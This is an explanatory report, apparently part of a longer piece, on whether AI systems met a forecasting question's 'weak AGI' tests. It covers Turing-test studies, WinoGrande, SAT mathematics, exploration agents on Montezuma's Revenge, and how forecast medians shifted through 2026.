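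RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* (2025) required a government to declare officially that an organisation in its own country had achieved AGI. An official who said "superintelligence" but never "AGI" wouldn't count, although most people regard superintelligence as the greater achievement. The question used the date of the declaration, so a government's declaration in 2026 that AGI had existed since 2024 would have been dated 2026.

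These questions are precise, but their answers are better evidence about companies and governments than about AI. A company might claim AGI early to attract customers, or hold back because some of its contracts depend on the declaration. The recorded answers at least show that no major laboratory claimed AGI outright in 2025, despite the excitement about AI.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative mentions an OpenAI employee who claimed in 2024 that the company had already achieved AGI, which he defined as being "better than most humans at most tasks". This is one of the clearest claims that AGI existed in 2024, but it was an employee's opinion, not a company announcement.

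### The definitions compared

The last column gives the answer for the end of 2024, or the closest available evidence.

| Question | What is tested | Who decides | Physical world? | Answer for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus general-AI question | Conversation, model assembly, academic questions and programming | Demonstration, developers' statement or panel of three | Yes | None; still open in 2026 |
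| Barnett's Turing test | Two hours of conversation with expert judges | Metaculus administrators | No | None |
| Persuasion Tournament, as described by Hadshar | Conversation, academic questions, programming and an Atari game | Presumably the organisers | No | None |
| Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 | No fixed test | The author and most industry experts | No | Not asked |
| Manifold market on AGI before 2025 | A description of humanlike reasoning and learning | The market's creator | No | No |
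| Manifold monthly poll on weak AGI | Respondents' own idea of AGI | Majority of respondents | No | About a third said yes during 2024 |
| Manifold market on Pfau's tasks | More than five of ten personal tasks | Pfau | No | No; yes for 2025 |
| Metaculus question on laboratories' claims | A public claim of AGI | Metaculus administrators | No | Not asked; no for 2025 |

None of these questions is recorded as resolving "yes" for 2024. The two that resolved "no" relied on personal judgement or a loose description, so neither rules out that a 2024 system could have passed a less demanding test.

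### Research definitions and the claims about GPT-6 Astra

Researchers' definitions vary about as much as forecasters' do. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists several. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of levels, one of which requires a system to be at least as good as an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle benchmarks, would consider AGI reached when no tasks remain that are easy for humans but hard for AI.

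In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition that scores a system from 0 to 100% on how well it matches a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities. Unlike a yes-or-no question, a score shows which abilities are missing. But it doesn't give a date for *weak* AGI unless someone chooses a pass mark, and any mark below 100% would be somewhat arbitrary.

The lack of an agreed definition led to a public argument in September 2026, after OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus was right about that, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim. Huang's post probably wouldn't have counted under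 Solflare's rules, since it didn't say that any particular company had achieved AGI.

Forrester, a research and advisory company, criticised both men. It complained that Marcus had helped develop Hendrycks' definition but then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which looked more like requirements for superintelligence. In August 2025, Forrester had published its own criteria, which defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, between 2026 and 2030.

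Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived, based mainly on results from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that improved its memory. Astra also wrote its own software tools as it played.

Forrester published its criteria a year in advance, which makes it harder to accuse it of choosing them to fit Astra. But its case is weaker than its headline suggests. By Forrester's own account, Astra only just passed the thresholds for two of the three abilities, and collaboration was the weak point. Forrester's first stage also only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with a definition of AGI that covers many domains. Forrester sells advice on how to prepare for AGI, so it isn't a disinterested judge.

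Forrester also acknowledged that what Astra learns during a session is lost when the session ends. The criteria allow this, because they only require a system to improve using its memory of the current context. Astra would fail under the stricter reading of "learn from experience" that some Manifold traders defended in 2025.

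## Results on the Turing, Winograd and SAT tests

Researchers and AI companies have published results for conversation, pronoun puzzles and school mathematics, three of the four tests in Anthony's question, but they rarely used his conditions. A score above his threshold may therefore come from an easier test than the one he described. This problem is worst for the Turing test.

### Five-minute Turing tests of GPT-4

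Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known Turing tests of language models, starting with a game on a public website. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, reported that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%, slightly more than GPT-3.5.

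Jones and Bergen (2024) then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays volunteers to take part in research. Some served as witnesses and tried to prove that they were human. The others were judges, and each judge exchanged messages with one witness for up to five minutes. The witness was randomly assigned and could be a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA.

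The researchers worked hard to make GPT-4 seem like an ordinary human. They prompted it to act like a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, made spelling mistakes and didn't take the game very seriously. They also told it to hide some of its knowledge, especially of languages and mathematics. The prompt included news from after the model's training, and the software delayed each reply according to its length, because an instant paragraph would have shown that it came from a machine.

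Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-3.5, 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. The 95% interval for GPT-4 ran from 44% to 63%, so the judges did no better than chance at identifying it as a machine. ELIZA's low score shows that they could recognise a bad chatbot and weren't simply guessing.

These results conflict with a prediction in *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* that even an unpractised judge could usually tell a bot from a human in two minutes. But it also suggested that clever prompting might be enough to stop a chatbot from giving itself away by knowing too much, which seems to have been right.

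The experiment had a weakness as a substitute for the Loebner contest, because each judge met only one witness, while Loebner judges could put the same question to a chatbot and a human and compare the answers. Judges who become suspicious of everyone will reject many real people, and these judges rejected a third of the humans they met.

### GPT-4.5 and the three-party test

Jones and Bergen's next study included the comparison that the earlier one lacked. It first appeared as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reported that three AI systems passed at least half the time when given a suitable prompt.

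Each judge had a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI on the other, and five minutes to decide which was which. Because the judge had to choose one as the human, a perfect imitation should be chosen 50% of the time. According to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), the first two groups of participants were 126 students from the university and 158 people recruited through Prolific.

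GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, won 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Judges chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% of the time with the same prompt, which is not significantly different from 50%. When the prompt said only that the model was taking part in a Turing test, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time and LLaMa won 38%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model for most of 2024, won only 21% of the time, slightly less than ELIZA's 23%. But its prompt gave it no persona, so its score is a poor guide to how well it could have done.

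The researchers then repeated the test with 205 new participants and a 15-minute limit. GPT-5 won 59% of the time and LLaMa won 56%, the same as in the shorter test. ELIZA fell to 17%. Extra time evidently didn't help ordinary judges much against LLaMa, although these were different judges from the first two groups.

| Test | Time limit | System | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
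| One witness (2024) | 5 minutes | GPT-4 with persona | 54% |
| One witness (2024) | 5 minutes | Real people | 67% |
| Person and AI together | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Person and AI together | 5 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| Person and AI together | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| Person and AI together | 5 minutes | GPT-4o without persona | 21% |
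| Person and AI together | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% |
| Person and AI together | 15 minutes | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |

A Loebner silver medal required a chatbot to fool two of four judges. If each judge had a 73% chance of choosing GPT-4.5 as the human, it would win silver in about 94% of contests. LLaMa, with its lower rate, would win in about 77%. GPT-4.5's odds arguably count as "reliable", but both estimates assume that Loebner judges would be as easy to fool as students and paid volunteers.

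### Whether informed judges would do better

A 15-minute test covers more than half of a 25-minute Loebner round. The administrators' requirement for well-informed, adversarial judges is harder to satisfy, since Jones and Bergen's participants were members of the public who mostly made small talk.

In the 2024 study, 36% of judges asked about personal details or daily activities, and only 13% tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen found that judges were right 78% of the time when they asked about logic or mathematics and 75% when they asked about human experiences. Judges who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, though they may have accused it because they had already worked it out. These figures are correlations, since the judges chose their own questions.

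It is less clear that knowing about AI helps people detect it. In the public game of 2023, people who knew more about language models, or had played more often, detected AI more accurately. In the controlled study of 2024, judges who said they knew more did no better than the others. I give more weight to the controlled study, but self-reported knowledge is a poor measure of skill. Someone can understand how a language model works without having practised detecting one, and a Loebner judge would want that practice.

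Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tried to make ordinary judges more effective. In their simple test, a person chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes with a human and an AI side by side, and the human tried to help the judge identify the AI. The judge and the human each earned an extra 50 cents, doubling their pay, if the judge chose correctly. A short quiz removed anyone who hadn't paid attention to the instructions.

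With these changes, judges caught the AI much more often. When the AI had a humanlike prompt, 18 of 41 judges caught it in the simple test, compared with 22 of 31 in the enhanced one. Without the prompt, the numbers were 28 of 41 and 27 of 29. The experiment introduced the money, the extra time and the second chat window together, so it can't show which helped most.

All the experiments also used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 405 billion for LLaMa-3.1-405B. It still fooled 9 of 31 judges in the enhanced test when given a humanlike prompt. The study is good evidence that the design of a Turing test affects the result, but it is a poor guide to what GPT-4.5 would have scored under the same design.

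Rahimov and colleagues also criticised the three-party study directly. The median conversation had only about eight messages, counting both sides, and participants switched between judging and playing the witness over eight rounds. They received no bonus for correct answers. About a quarter of the judges chose ELIZA over a real person, which is hard to explain if they were paying close attention. Judges also became less accurate with practice, though one would expect them to improve.

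A machine can beat 50% if judges have a mistaken idea of how people write and the machine fits that idea better than people do. Another of their objections, that a score above 50% shows something went wrong with the experiment, therefore goes too far. Judges in the three-party study tended to trust witnesses who made typing errors or didn't know things, and the persona prompt encouraged this behaviour. The 73% does measure how well GPT-4.5 fooled these judges. But a judge who knew about persona prompts would ignore the typing errors, so the result would probably not carry over to informed judges.

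Stricter tests of older models support that view. Rahimov and colleagues describe a study by Temtsin and colleagues in which judges could talk to a person and GPT-4 Turbo for as long as they liked. The judges identified the machine 97% of the time. If each Loebner judge had a 3% chance of being fooled, GPT-4 Turbo would win silver about once in 200 contests. In a much smaller study by Restrepo Echavarría, judges chatted over WhatsApp for about seven minutes and identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests.

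Conversation length probably doesn't fully explain the contrast with GPT-4's 54%. In the one-witness format, judges could not compare two witnesses, and Jones and Bergen had refined their persona through hundreds of games. LLaMa did as well in 15 minutes as in five, so a longer conversation seems to help mainly when the judge uses it to find a weakness.

In May 2026, Dolan still listed a comparison of computer-science experts with the general public as future research. Forecasters expected a stricter test to take several more years, even after GPT-4.5 beat paid volunteers in a five-minute test. In October 2025, months after that result, the estimate for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029.

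### The silver Turing question

A separate Metaculus question, on whether a system would pass the "silver" Turing test by 2026, might have provided an official answer. The closing prediction from its 791 forecasters was 60%, with the middle half of forecasts between 40% and 75%. In December 2024, Metaculus listed the question as awaiting resolution.

The 60% is a forecast made before GPT-4.5 existed, not a judgment of any model. "Awaiting resolution" doesn't mean that an AI had passed or failed. Even a "yes" would leave some doubt about whether a system had met Anthony's clause, which requires it to pass reliably.

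Earlier forecasts for the silver level were more cautious about 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written in 2023, cites a Metaculus community forecast that gave a 25% chance of a system reaching that level and meeting Anthony's other criteria by July 2024, and describes even that as hard to imagine.

### How WinoGrande works, and who passed it

The Winograd test is easier to assess because developers have published scores on WinoGrande, the dataset that Anthony names. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built this set of about 44,000 pronoun problems in 2019, after models had begun to do well on the original 273-problem Winograd Schema Challenge.

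The researchers asked crowd workers to write pairs of sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. Other workers then tried to solve them. The researchers discarded problems that people found ambiguous or could answer from word associations alone.

A further filter, called AfLite, looked for clues that human readers might miss:

1. A language model converts each problem into a list of numbers that represents its wording.
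2. The program trains many very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tests each classifier on problems outside its sample.
3. If the simple classifiers usually get a problem right, the program removes it, because its wording probably gives the answer away.
4. The program repeats the process with the remaining problems until few easy ones are left.

About 12,000 problems remained, and the researchers drew the test questions from these. People scored 94%, while the best models of the time scored 79%, even after training on all the practice problems.

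This filtering makes WinoGrande a reasonable example of the "robust version" that Anthony wanted. But AfLite can only detect clues that the 2019 language model represented and a simple classifier could use, so a more powerful model might find others.

GPT-4 scored 87.5%, just short of the required 90%, according to OpenAI's technical report of March 2023. The model's prompt included five worked examples. The public validation set has 1,267 problems, so the standard error on a score like this is just under one percentage point, and the 2.5-point shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

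Unicorn, a model from the Allen Institute, had already scored about 91% in 2021, but only after its developers trained it on WinoGrande's practice problems. Google's PaLM 2 seems to have been the first general-purpose language model reported above 90%, with 90.9% in May 2023, less than two months after the GPT-4 report. Not all leading models reached 90% after that. Anthropic reported 88.5% for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

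These scores could overstate or understate a model's ability. Contamination would inflate them, since a model that saw the public answers in training could have memorised some of them.

The other is that some of the official answers may be wrong or debatable, which lowers a good model's score. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong. A model that solved every problem would score 95%, and a model would have to solve about 94% of them to score 90%. GPT-4's 87.5% would then correspond to solving nearly 92%. People's score of 94% suggests that the error rate could be about this high, though people also make mistakes. Anthony's threshold applies to the reported score, so GPT-4 still misses it.

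The exact figures matter less today, partly because companies have mostly moved on to harder benchmarks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that scores 94% on WinoGrande is better than one that scores 91%, because some of the answers marked wrong may reflect mistakes in the answer key.

### GPT-4's SAT result

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, at about the 89th percentile of students, according to OpenAI's report. Anthony's criteria require the 75th percentile, or about 600. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 590, just below that threshold.

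GPT-4's score was easily high enough, but Anthony requires a system to work from images of the exam pages. GPT-4 received the questions as text, with images only where a question needed one. A version of GPT-4 that couldn't use images scored 690, ten points lower. That is a difference of about one question, so little of the result depended on vision.

There were smaller differences too. OpenAI bought practice exams from 2022 and 2023, whereas the criteria specify an exam from about 2015 to 2020, but the paper format was much the same in both periods. OpenAI also put worked answers from a similar exam into the prompt for multiple-choice questions. Anthony's text doesn't forbid this, and a student would normally have seen examples too.

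The old limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data would have been a much bigger obstacle. OpenAI didn't disclose what GPT-4 was trained on, but it looked for exam questions that appeared in the training data, ran each exam again without them, and reported the lower of the two scores. This is a useful check on whether GPT-4 had memorised a particular exam, but it doesn't show how many other SAT exams were in the training data.

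Under the 2020 wording, GPT-4's score of 700 could have counted only if OpenAI had stated that its training data met the limit, which it probably couldn't have done truthfully. Under the later wording, the only serious gap was the page images.

Models released by the end of 2024 could very likely have closed this gap. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini models all accepted photographs of documents, and GPT-4 had scored 100 points above the passing mark. At roughly ten points per question, a model with that margin could lose nine questions to misreading the page and still pass. A leading model of 2026 would almost certainly pass this test.

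### Mollick's claim that three tests had been passed

In March 2026, Ethan Mollick repeated his claim that only the Atari game remained to be passed. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he cited a post by Stefan Schubert and said the same models as before had passed the other three tests.

An experiment supports Mollick's choice of GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, which he was careful to call a weak test. GPT-4.5's result in the three-party study would have comfortably beaten the Loebner silver threshold. But the study used lay judges and five-minute conversations, so his claim holds only if one ignores the administrators' reading of the Turing test clause.

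PaLM 2 would have been a better model than GPT-3 to cite for the Winograd test, because GPT-3's reported scores are below the 90% threshold. OpenAI reported 77.7% on WinoGrande and at best 89.7% on the original 273 problems, and it found that 132 of those problems had been in GPT-3's training data. Blockchain.News traces the claim that GPT-3 passed to a 2020 study from the Allen Institute. The mistake may come from the institute's WinoGrande paper, which reported 90.1% on the original challenge, but for a different model.

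Mollick is right that GPT-4 scored high enough to meet the SAT threshold. Blockchain.News describes that threshold as roughly 75% accuracy, but it is the 75th percentile of students. It also places GPT-4 at the 93rd percentile in mathematics, which is the figure OpenAI gave for reading and writing. Neither error changes the outcome, because GPT-4's mathematics score was at the 89th percentile, still well above the 75th. Again, the missing condition is that the model work from images of the exam pages.

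These corrections weaken Mollick's list more than his broader point. By 2026, AI had reached the required scores on all three tests, although GPT-3 had not and nobody had reproduced Anthony's conditions exactly.

### Where the tests stood at the end of 2024

No one ran the Turing test under the stated conditions. The published evidence suggested that models of that period would fail, since judges with unlimited time identified GPT-4 Turbo as a machine almost every time. A more lenient reading could still date a pass to 2024, because Meta released LLaMa-3.1-405B in July 2024 and the later study found that it could hold its own against real people for 15 minutes. The persona prompt that made this possible came after the release, so a panel would have to decide whether Meta's 2024 description of the model already covered the ability.

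**Winograd schemas: met.** PaLM 2 had passed WinoGrande in 2023, narrowly, and Anthony's criteria don't exclude models that may have seen the problems before.

GPT-4 nearly met the SAT mathematics requirement under the later wording of the question. It comfortably exceeded the required score, but it did not work from page images alone. Under the 2020 wording, the limit on training data would have disqualified the result.

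Different models produced these results, but Anthony requires one system to pass every test. PaLM 2 accepted only text, so it couldn't have taken the SAT from images. GPT-4 could read images, but its published WinoGrande score was 2.5 points too low.

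## Montezuma's Revenge, the fourth test

By 2026, people who followed Anthony's question usually named the video game as the only test left. Ethan Mollick did so in March, and Blockchain.News, summarizing his post, guessed that he meant something like Breakout or Space Invaders. Either would be an easy test. The game is Montezuma's Revenge, which *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* had earlier called "the most fiendishly difficult Atari game". In 2015, DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen, far outscored a professional games tester at Breakout but scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge.

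### The game and its missing rewards

Robert Jaeger designed the game and Parker Brothers published it in 1984, according to the encyclopedia article *Montezuma's Revenge (video game)*. The first level is a pyramid of 24 connected rooms, with four keys and six locked doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys and walk past easier doors that would have earned points immediately. A player can finish the level without entering every room, so a high score or a completed level doesn't prove that a system has explored all 24.

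DQN learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that led to points. In Breakout, random movements soon hit the ball and score, so the program has successful actions to repeat. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program earns no points before the first key and loses none for falling off a ledge, so it can't tell from the score which early actions help.

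The play time allowed by Anthony's criteria is too short for this method to work. An Atari 2600 draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play come to 100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames. Programs usually hold each action for four frames, which leaves 5.4 million decisions. Suppose, as a simplification, that the route to the key had 30 points where the player must pick the right one of two moves, and any mistake was fatal. Random play would succeed about once in a billion attempts, but 5.4 million decisions allow only 180,000 attempts of that length. The real room allows more mistakes, but it is only the first of 24.

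One hundred hours is ample time for a person to learn this game. The usual human benchmark is 4,753 points, and AI Impacts' *Atari early* notes that the players who set the Atari benchmarks had two hours to practise. People recognise a key, a ladder and a skull before they touch the controls, so they don't have to search at random.

### How specialised agents reached the rooms

Researchers got past the missing rewards by paying programs for exploring. In 2018, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI published random network distillation, which works as follows:

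1. A neural network with random, fixed settings converts each screen into a list of numbers.
2. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the same screen.
3. Its predictions are good for screens it has seen often and poor for new ones.
4. The program receives the size of the error as a bonus, on top of any points in the game.

The program gets a bonus as soon as it enters a new room, and the bonus shrinks as the room becomes familiar. OpenAI reported that the program periodically found all 24 rooms, using only the screen and ordinary controls. But a training run took about 1.97 billion frames, or just over a year of continuous play.

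Another weakness of programs that explore by trial and error is that they may find a promising place, die, and rarely get back there. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber published in 2019, addressed this by keeping an archive of the distinct places it had reached. It shrank each screen to a coarse thumbnail and treated screens with the same thumbnail as one place. It then picked a place from the archive, restored the saved game state, acted at random for a while, and added any new places it found. A second phase trained a network to reproduce the best routes when the game was less predictable. In 1.2 billion frames, without any special knowledge of the game, the exploration phase found 37 rooms on average across the first levels and finished level one in 65% of runs.

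Go-Explore probably came closest to the play budget. *TopoExplore* (2026) reran it as a comparison for a newer method, and Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs. Successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours, so the fastest may have finished within 100 hours. But Go-Explore returned to earlier positions by restoring saved states, which a player on an Atari console can't do. Walking back each time would take many more frames. Ecoffet and colleagues later built a version that learned to return by playing, but it needed billions of frames and some knowledge of the game.

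DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. It received bonuses for reaching screens that were new in the current game and screens that were new in training as a whole. Many copies played at once, some exploring more than others, and a controller learned which style scored best at each stage. Its score on Montezuma's Revenge was about 9,350, roughly twice the human figure. DeepMind's headline results were scores, so they don't show how many rooms it explored.

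Agent57 was less general than its range of games suggests. It could master only one game at a time, as Superinteressante pointed out in *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos*, and DeepMind trained a separate copy for each.

| Agent | Result on the first level | Frames | Multiple of the budget | Clauses it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | All 24 rooms in some runs | 1.97 billion | 91 | Play budget, unified system |
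| Go-Explore, original | Level finished in 65% of runs | 1.2 billion | 56 | Play budget, standard controls, unified system |
| Go-Explore, 2026 rerun | All 24 rooms in 62% of runs | 42 million (median) | 2 | Usually play budget; standard controls, unified system |
| Agent57 | About 9,350 points | Tens of billions | About 1,000 or more | Play budget, unified system |

None of these programs could hold a conversation or sit an exam, so none would have qualified as weak AGI even with a run inside the budget. Research on such programs continues. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent that learns reusable skills on its own, such as crossing between distant parts of a level. The paper claims the best results so far on ten especially hard Atari games for agents that learn from a single stream of play, with some of the largest gains on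 Montezuma's Revenge.

### General-purpose models on the game itself

A language model has the opposite strengths. Its training text covers what keys are for, and probably includes walkthroughs of a game this famous. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, without any practice, on seven Atari games with rare rewards. It did well at some, including Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road. In Montezuma's Revenge, it identified that it needed the key but consistently failed to reach it.

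GPT-4o's attempt at Montezuma's Revenge is the most direct evidence about a 2024 model, but it falls well short of a full trial because GPT-4o had to play without any training, while Anthony's clause allows 100 hours to learn. More time might have helped if someone had given it a good way to keep notes, but notes wouldn't have fixed its poor control of the explorer's jumps.

Operator had a similar problem in its simplified imitation of the game. It figured out the hazards and a grappling tool, but then got stuck on a ladder for several minutes. The tester eventually realised that Operator couldn't see itself rising, so it kept concluding that the ladder didn't work and trying something else. Operator finished only after he told it to trust the button and keep pressing.

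Researchers were still setting modest targets in mid-2026. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the opening of Montezuma's Revenge into eight milestones, from reaching the foot of a ladder to unlocking a door and leaving the screen. A system that achieved all eight would still have 23 rooms left. The software that checks the milestones gets object positions from an automatic extractor. The visual-input clause would not allow a player that kind of help.

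The broadest recent test of general models on Atari, *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), leaves out Montezuma's Revenge. It uses 20 fast games that a person could understand from a 30-second clip, and excludes games with sparse feedback. The software paused the game while a model generated its reply, which could contain up to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and other models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some repeated old sequences of moves whatever was on the screen. Specialised agents came first in 14 of the 16 games where the researchers could compare them. A model that can't tell which way a skull is rolling would have trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, even if it had memorised the map.

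### Wins at other games, and the help behind them

Fu and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which has finished much longer games than Montezuma's Revenge. The most similar of these is probably Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game that also requires timed movement. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast connected Astra to Portal through a tool that paused the game between moves. Astra received screenshots, as Anthony's clause requires, but also the player's position, which the clause seems to forbid.

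A model could pause the game to think and still pass, even if it took a minute before each jump. The clause limits it to the *equivalent* of 100 hours of real-time play, which most naturally means that only time in the game counts toward the limit.

Other victories relied on more help. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. It played through a text terminal, wrote its own scaffold, and could consult the game's source code. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four copies of Google's model defeated the game's final dragon by writing programs for a standard code library, which handled tasks such as pathfinding. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that they wrote 2,783 programs in just over a day of play. Astra also cleared the first zone of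 World of Warcraft without seeing any images. It read the server's messages and planned its routes from the server's map files, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*.

These runs show that leading models can plan over many hours and recover from mistakes, but they are little evidence of how well models play from pixels. Models have done much worse when their only input is the screen and the clock keeps running, though those results are older. In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten popular games from the 1990s under those conditions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. Astra is also unreliable in long games. Tom's Hardware reports in *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* that Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour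 Minecraft test, but spent several hours farming potatoes after an explosion.

### Unmet or only untried

No developer or outside tester appears to have claimed publicly that a general-purpose model has explored all 24 rooms. The criterion can fairly be called unmet for the models of 2024, because GPT-4o failed at the first key and stronger models released in 2025 made very little progress in similar games. For Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the criterion is better described as untried, because nobody has published a serious attempt with either model. The lack of published attempts is weak evidence that these models can't do it, since someone may have tried and not reported a failure.

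Some people think the silence only shows that nobody has a reason to try. A trader on Manifold similarly argued that no developer would bother to clean its training data for a Metaculus question, as the old SAT clause required. The argument is more convincing for the SAT clause, because cleaning the data could make a commercial model worse, while attempting Montezuma's Revenge would leave the model unchanged.

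The test would also be affordable, probably costing thousands of dollars. With Fu and colleagues' design, 100 hours of play would take at least 360,000 calls to the model and about 1.8 billion input tokens (small chunks of text or image). The Minecraft team processed 1.35 billion input tokens in 24,000 calls, at an estimated cost of $520. Montezuma's Revenge would cost more because the model would have to write 15 times as many replies. A system that learned quickly would need far less than the full 100 hours.

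Enthusiasts already spend hundreds of dollars on runs like these for the publicity, and being the first to complete the last test for "weak AGI" would surely bring some. But they seem to prefer newer games. *10k challenge can ai finish a game* offers $10,000 for an AI that beats Gambonanza without prior knowledge of it, which took the prize's sponsor about two hours. Lack of interest could therefore plausibly explain why nobody has published an attempt with Astra, which had been out for only weeks when most of these runs took place. It can't explain the earlier failures, because somebody did try in those cases.

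Forecasters expected AI to master the game before long. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) is about learning it in less than 30 minutes, compared with the 100 hours Anthony allows. At one point, its 62 forecasters predicted this would happen in April 2026.

### Whether the game measures something the other tests miss

The best defence of the clause is that it tests whether a system can learn an unfamiliar environment quickly, which an exam or a set of pronoun puzzles can't show. Results up to 2025 support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do mathematics far beyond the SAT but couldn't get past the beginning of most old video games. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues concluded from such failures that when a language model faces a new game, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans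 can still beat AI at video games*).

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict that, at least for one kind of game. The benchmark consists of abstract puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves, beat the median person on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The number of actions matters here because a program that succeeds by brute force needs an enormous number, as the Atari agents did.

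ARC-AGI-3 is also a fairer test of learning than Montezuma's Revenge is now, because ARC Prize keeps some of its games private, whereas maps and walkthroughs of the Atari game have been online for decades. A language model that explored all 24 rooms in 2026 might be following directions it had read, much as Astra consulted NetHack's source code. The programs of 2018 couldn't read such guides, so the game was unfamiliar to them.

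But in the turn-based ARC games, nothing moves until the player acts, and the same action always has the same effect. They don't test whether a model can time a jump over a rolling skull, the kind of task that GPT-4o failed at and the models in AtariBench struggled with. Astra also did much worse when it had to rely on its own written notes, and exploring 24 rooms over many hours would demand more of its memory than a short puzzle does. Astra's success at the ARC games makes it likely that it could work out what to do in Montezuma's Revenge, but only an attempt would show whether it could carry out the moves from the screen alone.

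## Forecasts of the date and of what would follow

When Anthony opened his question in 2020, the first twenty or so people to answer it expected weak AGI around 2050. Two years later, the median was October 2042. In about a year it fell by almost 17 years, to January 2026, a figure The Decoder reported soon after the release of GPT-4, with 747 forecasters. From 2024 to 2026, the median moved back and forth between late 2026 and the summer of 2028, although AI models improved greatly.

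### How the median date moved

The dates stored with old copies of the question are often wrong, so the number of forecasters is a better guide to their order. It counts everyone who has ever answered, so it normally only rises. The Metaculus median was 12 November 2027 with 1,516 forecasters and 21 October 2027 with 1,523. Both figures must be older than the December 2024 median of 14 October 2026, when Anthony's question had 1,581 forecasters. So the median date moved later after spring 2023, moved about a year earlier before the end of 2024, and then moved later again.

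| When | Forecasters | Median date | Middle-half range | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 747 | January 2026 | | About 2½ years |
| Before December 2024 | 1,516 | 12 November 2027 | December 2025 to June 2032 | |
| Before December 2024 | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | |
| December 2024 | 1,581 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 | 22 months |
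| July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 22 months |
| August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 months |
| October 2025 | About 1,700 | 17 October 2027 | | 24 months |
| March 2026 | | 11 April 2028 | | 25 months |
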